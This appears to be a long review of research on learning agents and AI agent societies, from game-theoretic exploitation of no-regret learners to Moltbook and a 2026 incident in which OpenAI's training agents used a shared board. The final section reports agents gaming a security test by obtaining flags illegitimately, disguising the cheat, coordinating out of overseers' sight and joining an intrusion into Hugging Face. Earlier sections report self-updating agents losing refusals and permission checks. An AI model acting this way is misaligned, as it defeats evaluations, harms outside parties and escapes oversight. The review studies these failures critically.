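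The learner still earns 1 per round, as before, so the leader's strategy has not lowered its long-run earnings. But the leader can earn more by alternating between Up and Down once Right is ahead by two points. Each Up shrinks the lead to one point and each Down restores it, so the learner stays with Right. The leader then earns 4 and 3 in turn, an average of 3.5, and the learner's average drops to 0.5. If the leader played Up more than half the time, Left would eventually catch up.

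The figure of 3.5 is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn per round by committing to a fixed mix of actions when the learner gives its best reply. (If two replies are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes the one the leader prefers.)

### How much a leader can extract

The standard measure of how well a learner has done is its regret. After T rounds,

regret = (total reward of the best single action) − (total reward earned).

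If a learner has earned 60 points in 100 rounds and always playing Right would have earned 70, its regret is 10. A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. This protection is limited because the comparison takes the leader's moves as given and ignores how the leader would have responded to other play.

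In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, a leader can get at least about the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner. The leader can get no more than that in the long run if one side's gain is always the other's loss, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. The learner in the small game has only two actions, so the leader cannot earn more than 3.5 per round there in the long run.

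With three actions a leader can do better against many common learners. These are mean-based, which means that they rarely choose an action whose total past reward is clearly behind. The example that Deng and colleagues give looks like this, with 0.1 in place of a payoff that they let shrink towards zero:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

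The leader wants the outcome to be Bottom and Right, but a learner that expects Bottom will choose Middle. The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader instead plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000. The next table shows what each action would have earned the learner by then.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0 | −900 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −900 | 0 | 0 |

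The learner plays Left at first, then switches to Right from about round 1,100, because Middle did so badly in the first half that it catches up only in the last round. The leader earns nothing for 1,100 rounds and 2 a round for the other 900, an average of 0.9 a round. As the small payoff shrinks, this average approaches 1.

The learner's total is about 0, as good as the best single action would have earned, so it has practically no regret. But in the 900 rounds in which it played Right, Middle would have earned it 900 points. Swap regret counts this loss because it compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the learner chose that action. A learner with no swap regret would have stopped playing Right in the second half, and the leader could not have kept its advantage.

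This protection is necessary as well as sufficient. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, there is a game in which a leader can earn well above the Stackelberg value. However, the protection may come too late to be of much use, because the leader's advantage can fade very slowly (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026). Games with private information or several moves per round need stronger conditions.

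A leader needs to know the learner's payoffs or discover them by playing. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which finding the best fixed mix against a mean-based learner takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. The same search is fast against a learner with no swap regret. According to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a leader facing two learners instead of one may get less than the Stackelberg value.

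### Learners that never settle

Learning agents need not reach a stable outcome at all. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who often picks rock teaches the opponent to pick paper, which teaches the first player to pick scissors, and so on. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, described two such learners with the equation

dx_i/dt = x_i × (average payoff of move i − average payoff of all the player's moves),

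where x_i is how often a player picks move i. Moves that do better than the player's average become more frequent. A win paid 1 and a loss −1. In the main version, a tie paid one player a small amount ε at the other's expense.

In the game's only equilibrium, both players pick each move a third of the time, but the learners did not approach it. With ε = 0, they circled it in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues list measurements for five starting points at higher values of ε. Three of the five led to chaos with ε = 0.25, and four did with ε = 0.5. Chaos here means that tiny differences at the start grow until the players' moves become unpredictable. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that one cannot tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce.

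In the long run, the players earned as much on average as they would have at equilibrium, but their earnings fluctuated more. Regular cycles are also risky because an opponent who can extrapolate them can predict what comes next, which is much harder when play is chaotic.

In other games, chaos can leave agents worse off than they would be at equilibrium. This happens in the model of *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, where agents whose interests largely coincide can keep failing to coordinate. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied complicated games with random payoffs and found that the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. The forecasts for the security monitors relied on calculating a resting point, which a group of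 learners may never reach even if it exists.

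## Groups whose members keep rewriting themselves

The pricing agents in the previous section learned from their own profits. Agents can also adopt a neighbour's whole strategy, or train on text that their own group has written. In both cases, the group changes the members themselves as well as their choices. This section starts with simulated robots that copy one another, because their rules are simple enough for researchers to calculate where the group will end up.

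### Copying whoever did better

Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, studied robots that learn to move at a target speed. Each robot has a policy, meaning the settings that control its movement, and a memory that holds a running average of its recent speed. The closer this average is to the target, the higher the robot's reward. When two robots meet, they compare rewards, and robot i becomes the teacher of robot n with probability

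½{1 + tanh[α(R_i − R_n)]}.

With α = 1, a robot with a lead of 0.25 becomes the teacher 62% of the time. The student then replaces its policy and memory with the teacher's. Small random mutations keep the policies from becoming identical.

If x_i is the share of robots with policy i, and α is small, the shares change as

dx_i/dt = c x_i (R_i − R̄) + mutations,

where c reflects how often and how selectively the robots copy, R_i is the average reward of robots with policy i, and R̄ is the average over all robots. A policy spreads while it earns more than the average and declines while it earns less. Without the mutations, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types spread through a population. Sato and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players followed the same equation, but they could go round in circles because a move's payoff depended on what the opponent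 played. In the robot model, a policy's reward doesn't depend on how many others use it, so the population climbs towards a peak in R_i and stays near it.

That peak may not be where the designer intended. Jung and colleagues call R_i the effective reward, and it includes the effects of noise. When the reward is the negative squared distance from a target, noise lowers the effective reward by the variance of the robot's memory. In one of their models, robots with a higher speed setting also move more erratically. The table shows the calculation for this model with a target speed of 2, infrequent copying, and the other quantities set to 1.

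| Speed setting | Penalty for missing the target | Penalty for noise | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −1.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The group settles at 1.5, although the reward function peaks at 2. Someone who checked only the reward function would find nothing wrong with it.

More frequent copying makes the error worse because students copy memories as well as settings. A robot whose recent speed happened to be close to 2 passes on that record along with its setting, so the student has a high reward that its own movement didn't earn. By the formula that Jung and colleagues derive, the best setting falls to about 1.1 when the effective copying rate equals the rate at which memories update, and to about 0.7 when it is ten times as high. If robots copy only the policy, the final speed no longer depends on how often they copy.

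The theory also predicts that a population learns at a rate proportional to the variance of its policies. If all the robots start identical, they have nothing to learn from one another until mutations produce some variety. Simulations with up to 16,000 robots mostly agreed with the theory, but these robots never collided, and each had only one or two settings to learn.

### Clustering without a reward for it

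Agents can also develop a group behaviour they aren't directly rewarded for, even if they never copy one another. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* by Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), groups of 25 or 50 agents searched a field for hidden targets and earned one point for each target they found. They could see only other agents in a narrow cone ahead and whether any of those had recently found a target. Each agent learned separately and kept its own policy, so the replicator equation doesn't describe them.

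Agents with a short visual range learned to search as if they were alone. In one setting, once they could see six steps ahead, they instead learned to turn at almost every step until they saw a successful agent, then move straight towards it. At the same visual range, the number of targets they found rose sharply and they began to cluster. When agents had to compete for the same targets, they needed to see further before their behaviour changed in this way.

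The change is sharp, but the range over which it happens doesn't shrink to zero as the group grows, so it isn't a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Near the threshold, the same trained agents sometimes clustered and sometimes stayed dispersed, depending on their starting positions, so inspecting the agents would not be enough to predict what the group will do. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues leave open how learners would adapt to members whose behaviour is fixed, so it is unknown whether a few committed agents could change what such a group does.

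### Language-model agents that update themselves

A language-model agent can change its own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the steps it follows to produce an answer). In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes make agents less safe without anyone intending it. They mostly tested single agents, so their results concern what happens to a member before it influences a group.

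To study changes to the weights, the researchers examined models that had written their own training tasks and learned from solving them. All of these models did worse on safety tests afterwards, even though their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models they followed over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that had chosen its own exercises stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

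Shao and colleagues tested two agents, one that updated its memory and one that revised its workflow, and measured how often each refused requests for harmful code. The memory agent had first summarised its experience of fixing software bugs over three rounds, and the workflow agent had spent 20 rounds improving its procedure for ordinary programming tasks. As a simple fix, the researchers then changed the memory agent's prompt to describe its memories as references rather than rules, and added a safety reminder to a step in the other agent's workflow.

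| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with fix | Harmful success before | Harmful success after | Harmful success with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result may simply reflect how the improved procedure chooses its answers. It generates three and selects one, usually the most detailed. If the model refuses each attempt independently 36.3% of the time, and the procedure always selects an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens 4.8% of the time. That is close to the measured 5.6%, so the model itself need not have become less cautious. The extra coding advice in the prompt could also have contributed to the memory result, regardless of what the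 agent had learned from experience.

In another experiment, memory abruptly changed a customer-service agent's behaviour. The agent remained stable for the first 50 of 100 simulated conversations. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. In a related test with 40 invented histories, leading models including GPT-5 repeated whatever had scored well before, against the interests of users or the business, in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the histories. Because the experimenters wrote the histories, the figure doesn't show how often an agent would accumulate such a history by itself.

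The results for tools show change less clearly. Eight models created a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it where a flaw would matter. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. The paper's introduction gives a rate of over 76%, which *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats, but that is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. The test also has no baseline measurement, so it shows that models make unsafe tools but doesn't show that they become less safe over time.

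### The argument that a closed society must lose its safety training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, be completely isolated and remain safe. The argument goes like this:

1. Human standards define an ideal probability distribution π* over everything an agent could write, with nearly all of it on safe texts. The society becomes less safe as its own distribution P_t moves away from π*. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π*(z) log[π*(z) / P_t(z)], summed over all texts z. It is large if the society rarely writes texts that π* favours.
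2. In an isolated society, the next state depends only on the present one.
3. The society's weights, Θ, therefore cannot gain information about π*. In symbols, I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.
4. Each round, the agents train on a sample of N texts that they wrote themselves. A kind of text with probability p is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/N and a large sample, that is about 37%.
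5. If a kind of text is missing, along with everything similar to it, the agents tend to produce it less often afterwards.
6. Rare kinds of safe text therefore fade away. Their probability goes either to unsafe texts or to other safe ones, and the society moves further from π* in both cases.

Step 3, the information-theoretic step, doesn't support "must", because information that cannot increase can still stay the same. If each agent kept a copy of its original weights and checked every update against it, the society would still be isolated, but the information in those weights would never be lost. The model that Wang and colleagues analyse excludes this only because it retrains every agent on the latest sample alone.

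Information about safety is also different from safe behaviour, because an agent that reliably breaks every rule carries as much information about the rules as one that follows them. A society of agents could become dangerous without losing any information about human standards, or lose some of it and remain harmless.

The conclusion therefore depends on steps 4 to 6, but these apply to anything rare, including unsafe text. If a society writes 1,000 texts per round and one in a thousand is unsafe on average, 37% of rounds will contain no unsafe text. According to step 5, unsafe text should then fade as well. The argument is more convincing where the safe response is rare. A group that spends its time on programming exercises seldom needs to refuse a dangerous request, so its training data may contain few refusals. This would fit the decline that Shao and colleagues found in self-trained models,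 though it doesn't make the decline inevitable.

The distance in step 1 also counts some harmless changes as a loss of safety. A society that politely refused every question would be useless and very far from π*, but not dangerous. The formal result, that isolated societies "typically" degrade, is therefore weaker than the abstract's claim that a safe one is impossible.

The comparison with thermodynamics doesn't close the gap. Wang and colleagues describe safety as a state of low entropy, or high order, that decays unless something outside maintains it, but one of the failures they list, endless repetition of one sentence, is the most orderly output possible.

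### What the experiments measured and what feedback changes

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of self-updating system built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds each. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them, and both updated their weights. In the second, agents talked to one another and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then attacked the models with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

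Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the system that updated its weights, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The memory system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. These results show that self-updating can make a small model less safe, but not that isolation was the cause, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that received outside feedback. Their examples from Moltbook, the agent network in the next section, are selected conversations and don't provide that comparison.

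In theory, outside feedback removes the limit in step 3 because it can bring new information about human standards into the system. This makes recovery possible, but the outcome depends on what the feedback rewards. The customer-service agent got worse because of outside feedback: simulated customers rated it highly for giving refunds. Their ratings reflected satisfaction, so they did nothing to preserve the agent's caution about refunds.

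Wang and colleagues propose several remedies:

- a filter, run by people or fixed rules, that removes unsafe text before the agents train on it;
- regular comparisons with the original model, and a return to an earlier version if the agents have drifted too far;
- more random output or fresh data from outside, to preserve variety;
- deletion of old or unsafe memories.

They tested none of them. A society could in principle return to an earlier version on its own, because doing so needs no new information from outside. This is another reason to doubt the impossibility claim.

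The fixes Shao and colleagues tried give a rough idea of how much a light intervention can achieve. Besides the results in the table, extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling agents to check outside software for danger before adopting it worked better, raising one model's refusal rate for software with hidden malicious code from 7% to 69%. All of these were single corrections, so they are little evidence of what continuous feedback could do.

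### How one member's changes reach the others

An altered agent can affect others without changing their weights. Suppose ten agents share a memory, and one of them writes that Courier A loses parcels. Another reads the note and creates a booking skill, a reusable piece of instructions or code, that always chooses Courier B. A third copies the skill and adapts it for international orders. Both skills will still choose Courier B if the note is deleted, because they work without it.

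*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) surveys 683 papers and treats such changes of role as the central problem. A remark that was harmless as one agent's observation can become unsafe as a general rule, even if nobody wrote it with bad intent. Chen, Feng and colleagues found many studies of how bad information enters a memory and how to block it there, but little evidence on repairing what other agents have since made from it. The security monitors recovered within a few rounds because new interactions replaced their old memories, but a shared skill stays until someone removes it.

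Lin and colleagues argue that selection can spread unsafe skills without an attacker. If a group keeps the skills that finish tasks fastest, a skill that skips a permission check has an advantage over one that includes it. In the replicator equation, the check lowers R_i, so the safer skill becomes less common even though every agent is only trying to do its job. As with the robots, the effective reward differs from the intended one.

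A manipulator could use the same mechanism by exaggerating its results. In the robot model, a robot that reported a very high reward would become the teacher in almost every meeting, and its policy would spread without any argument in its favour. Lin and colleagues list false success reports as a threat to groups that share what they learn. They expect changes to spread fastest where most agents are connected and more slowly between loosely linked teams.

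Evidence for such spread in large groups of language-model agents is limited. In one study that Lin and colleagues cite, a self-copying message passed between agents in 64.5% of 1,800 trials. This shows that transmission is possible, but not how far a change would spread through a population whose members keep learning. Chen and colleagues point out that showing a change persists in one agent does not show that it spreads to others.

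Lin and colleagues also expect a tipping point above which altered agents take over the population. They base this on an analogy with population genetics and give no measured threshold. The thresholds measured in the naming game varied so much between models and words that an analogy isn't enough to predict the threshold for a group whose members are also changing.

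## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, hosts the largest group of language-model agents that the public can watch. Only AI agents may post, comment and vote there, but people can read it. Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. In its first days the agents seemed to debate their own consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete. Several research groups have since analysed the public data and disagree about what happened.

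### How an agent comes to post

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working on its owner's computer. The owner adds Moltbook to OpenClaw and confirms ownership by email and a post on X. A timer called the heartbeat then wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. Posts go into topic communities called submolts. Other agents vote posts up or down, and the feed can rank them by score. An agent's karma is the total approval it has collected.

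Owners can tell their agents what to post at any time, and they write a file that describes the agent's personality. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week to see how much this file matters. Average contribution length ranged from 9 to 261 words among agents with the same model but different personality files, and from 92 to 216 words when only the model differed.

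It is unclear how many people run the agents. In Moltbook's exposed database, the security firm Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents belonging to about 17,000 people. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, all but eight had a single agent. Both counts can be right, because most registered agents never posted and one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had a default picture and no description.

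The site is still active but much smaller than it was. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that it received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day in early October. The number of weekly active agents had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000.

### What Moltbook shares with Reddit

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents over eight months. They first removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were under 1% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

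Otherwise, Moltbook broadly resembles a human forum. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most get little attention, and a few communities hold most of the posts. The percentage by which a discussion grows in half an hour also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier researchers had found on Twitter.

Votes are the main exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many, since upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79. A general reluctance to vote can't explain this, because it would lower the count by the same proportion for small and large discussions. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes, which make up 0.3% of all votes, and the author's standing, but they leave the cause open.

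They attribute the shared regularities to agents following majorities and preferring popular content. That may be right, but the feed could produce many of the same patterns. If agents comment on whatever the feed puts at the top, a few posts will collect most of the comments and older posts will lose attention, whether or not the agents care what others think.

### Complaints about spam

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for social norms among 148,335 agents in the site's first month. They grouped the posts in each of 189 larger communities by similarity and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. In 130 communities, at least one group did. These are norms in a weak sense, since a recurring kind of post can come from a shared template as easily as from a shared expectation.

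Feng and colleagues' evidence for enforcement comes from reactions to a flood of spam. More than half of all posts in the data were short blocks of code for trading a token called mbc-20, and on 9 February they made up 96% of the day's posts. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities the spam had never reached. But a complaint enforces a norm only if it changes someone's behaviour, and the count doesn't show that any did.

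Feng and colleagues also conclude that agents post more after a success. They measure this by the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted post. An agent whose most upvoted post came early, say during the launch boom, would have a high share even if it kept posting at the same pace, so the measure doesn't show that upvotes led agents to post more.

The agents' posts were barely related to the interests in their public profiles. Only 5.8% of posts matched their author's profile better than 95% of random pairings did, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is compatible with the strong effect of personality files, because the public profile is separate from the personality file and is usually a short tagline.

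### A network without conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and concluded that it reproduces the form of a social network without its function. About 60% of posts got no comments. Where there were comments, 86% of threads contained only direct replies to the post, and 91% of authors never commented in their own thread. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. De Marzo and colleagues found deeper threads, typically with three levels, but they looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments.

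Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Half of all first comments arrived within a minute, which Zerhoudi and colleagues consider too fast for reading and composing a reply, but a language model can do both in seconds. Agents can also influence one another without conversing, as in the majority-following experiments, where they only read a list of other agents' choices. If an agent read the feed and then wrote a similar post, a count of replies would not include that influence.

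The study's most useful evidence is a comparison of activity before and after each change to Moltbook's instruction files, based on 41 archived versions that Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered.

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 |
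| 25 February | Puzzle to verify new posts, looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

Other things changed at the same time, and cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community was back at 53% after 25 February. Still, the drop in first-day activity is hard to explain without the new limits. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist.

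Whoever edits the checklist can therefore steer thousands of agents at once, which no ordinary account can do. The agents would then change together without influencing one another, much as copies of one model agree because they share a prior.

### Separating people from programs by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, asked who was behind the posts that made headlines. The method assumes that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, and that a person who prompts an agent does so irregularly. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts:

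CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval.

An agent with intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts has a CoV of about 0.2, while one with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours has a CoV of about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. The data covered two weeks and 55,932 agents, but only 9,838 had posted the required five times. Of these, 15% counted as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced.

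Li then used keywords to find the first post on each of six themes and checked the timing of its author's posts. A second test used an outage after a security breach, when Moltbook went offline and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that themes that depended on people would become rarer afterwards.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share of posts before and after the outage | Li's verdict |
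|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Human |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean religion | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell to two fifths | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Mixed |

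Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### How far the timing can be trusted

An agent can be fully autonomous and still fail Li's test. At each heartbeat it decides whether to post. If it does so with probability p, independently each time, the number of heartbeats from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Therefore

CoV = √(1 − p).

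An agent that posts at one heartbeat in five has a CoV of 0.89, which puts it in the undecided group. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three quarters of its heartbeats.

Interruptions raise the figure further. Li reports that the outage lasted 44 hours. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, but the outage stretches one of its ten intervals to 44 hours, its CoV is 1.5 and it counts as human-influenced. Li excluded intervals under one second but describes no correction for the outage. Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent with ten four-hour intervals followed by forty half-hour ones has a CoV of 1.17, even with no human involvement.

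Automated agents can also work in bursts, so irregular activity doesn't necessarily come from a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents were irregular, with median intervals below four minutes, a pace no person could keep up by hand. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's because they counted comments as well as posts. Li acknowledges that an owner can schedule prompts, so regular activity doesn't prove that an agent is autonomous.

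Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 37% overall, which Li takes as a sign that people came back first. But Li writes elsewhere that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners. The dates are also inconsistent. The stated shutdown and restart are about 68 hours apart, and Li's data include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

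The verdicts on the six themes don't follow even if the timing is accepted. Of the agents that first posted on each theme, four had known timing, and none of them was regular. But only 15% of classifiable agents were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", so the first matching post may not be the one that others imitated. All six themes also became rarer after the outage, including "my human", whose decline Li attributes to a disruption of the platform's suggestions rather than to missing owners.

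Other evidence that people were involved is stronger. Li cites a 404 Media investigation that found the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people getting around the agent check to run spam campaigns. People clearly staged some of the famous content, but Li's 55% is not a usable estimate of how much.

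### A few loud accounts

Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li had collected up to 5 February, posting nearly all of theirs on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a common script. They wrote 0.5% of the comments over the following days. The 32% may be too high for the site as a whole, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on the busiest day of that week, over five times as many as Li had for the entire period.

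Upvotes are concentrated too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of them, and that the agent with the most karma had written only four posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 10% of posts received 97% of all upvotes.

An agent has influence when it changes what other agents write, and volume and karma are poor measures of that. Li's closest measurement is the length of messages in threads started by irregular agents, which falls from 119 words in the post to 16 in a reply to a reply. This shows only that the replies are shorter, though Li interprets it as human influence wearing off.

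### Collective behaviour, imitation or human direction

The three explanations can all apply to the same episode. An owner may have told an agent to found a religion, the model may have learned how joke religions sound from its training data, and other agents may have joined in because the posts were in their feed.

Data from a longer period suggest that agents repeat themselves more than they copy one another. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart posts are in meaning for 30,076 regularly active agents. On its scale, two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same agent within a week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own posts fell by 0.013 a week, while its distance from the most similar posts by other agents fell by only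 0.002 a week.

Owners also keep intervening. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of unusually distinctive agents and found that 94% had changed their agent's set-up and about two thirds did so at least weekly. Moltbook therefore isn't isolated, so it can't test the argument that isolated self-updating societies must become unsafe.

Logs from the owners' computers would settle whether humans directed the posts, since they show which posts followed an instruction. Without these logs, researchers can run their own agents, as Wilson and colleagues did, and not direct them. If those agents post about religion or consciousness, these themes can arise without an owner asking for them. To test for imitation of training data, researchers could give the same agents a feed without any posts on these themes. If the themes still appeared just as often, they would not depend on what other agents post.

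To show that agents influence one another, researchers would have to randomly vary what the agents see. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a trial on a human platform in which a single added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. A post about Crustafarianism influences agents if those that see it write about the religion more often than identical agents that don't. If separate copies of the site ended up with different religions, the religion would be a convention, like the letters in the naming game.

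Moltbook's public data can't replace such experiments because they record what each agent wrote but not what it had just read. Agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026 left a record of both. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses that record to test whether copying could explain what the agents did.

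## The message boards shared by OpenAI's agents in 2026

A small German wiki collected about 18,000 posts from agents that used it as a message board. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia attribute the agents' behaviour to copying in the title of their paper. Even if they are right, an agent may have repeated a post because others had done so or because the post solved its problem. A separate, larger board inside OpenAI is better evidence on why agents copied, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

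Two accounts of it appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts.

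### A board that started twice

On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload the file. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents found such notes the next day and left their own. OpenAI had started these agents separately and meant them to work alone. In early July, their traffic caused an outage, and rebuilding the service erased the message board.

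On 7 July, OpenAI resumed a security test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was one of them and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

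By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The count of agents comes mainly from a search for transcripts that mention the board, which returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cheating was the board's main subject from early on, well before the intrusion, though the figure of 700 is sometimes mistaken for the number of agents that discussed it.

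### What newcomers made of earlier messages

Newcomers mostly treated the board as a stroke of luck. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one reasoned. They could follow heavily abbreviated posts that seem to lack the necessary context. METR thinks this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Many joined a project already under way without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

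Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read in the paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Because they expected this check, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. PHASEONE10841 passed the mistaken belief on to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised much of this work.

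The belief was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and normally could not tell the others how it had done. The agents' agreement was therefore not evidence for the claim, and many of them may have taken the claim from the paper rather than from one another.

### Conventions, vocabulary and roles

Agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by illegitimate means, and they warned newcomers not to look. They wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed and VETO to block a plan. A shared file could have an "owner". When one owner stopped responding and its file disappeared, a teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. No one objected, so the teammate put up its own copy, and the owner later thanked it.

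The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and took the silence as consent. Anyone could also post under another agent's name. After this caused a mix-up on 13 July, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and 19 of them posted the keys needed to check their signatures. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Mailboxes became a convention among the agents within days. On 9 July, an agent created a personal directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third agent's inbox and made one like it. By 13 July, mailboxes held 19,504 messages. Similar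 agents with the same problem can arrive at the same idea separately, but a mailbox is useful only once others write to it.

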